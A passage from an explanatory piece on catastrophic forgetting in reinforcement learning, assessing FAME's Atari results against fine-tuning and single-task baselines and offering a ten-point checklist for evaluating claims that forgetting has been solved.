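FAME did much better than ordinary fine-tuning on all three games. By this estimate, it also beat the single-task score in Breakout, but it reached only about 57% of the single-task score in Space Invaders and 68% in Freeway. The Space Invaders estimate is based on three runs and could be quite inaccurate. One sequence never included Freeway, which may have lowered the averages for that game. Breakout returned several times in most sequences, so a single-task agent with the same total practice might have scored more than 11. The learning curves of the agent with fresh weights would give a proper reference,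 at least for a single visit to a game.

The forgetting scores, 0.72 for FAME and 1.26 for fine-tuning, are harder to use because Sun and colleagues divide each game's figures by their standard deviation across all the methods tested. Adding one method with severe forgetting would change every method's score. The scores can rank the methods in the table, but they don't show how many points any agent lost.

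### A checklist for claims that forgetting is solved

1. Look for single-task runs with the same network, settings and amount of practice. Human scores, published scores and the agent's own best can all make a remedy look better than it is.
2. Check the score straight after each task as well as at the end. In Sun and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, a method that averaged its training targets over past tasks had a forgetting score of only 0.07, but its final success rate was about 1%. They point out that it had learned almost nothing it could forget.
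3. Find out whether tasks return. If they do, ask for scores just before each return, when the agent has gone longest without practice.
4. List the help the agent receives, such as task labels, task-specific weights, separate buffers or a store of old data. The comparison agents should have the same help, or at least the same total memory.
5. Compare the remedy with simple alternatives, including a buffer large enough for every task and Double DQN. A new method that beats only a plain DQN with a tiny buffer has not beaten much.
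6. Check whether the result holds for a longer sequence and a different order. Pseudo-rehearsal kept three games but declined over six.
7. Look at individual runs, since an average can hide a split between success and complete failure.
8. Make sure that the score measures success at the task. A cap at human level hides losses above it, and a reward for being near a goal can be high for an agent that never gets there.
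9. Look for tests between task switches, since an agent can lose a skill and regain it before the next scheduled test.
10. See what the tuning aimed at. If the researchers chose the penalty's strength for the best final score on one sequence, a new sequence is the fairer test.
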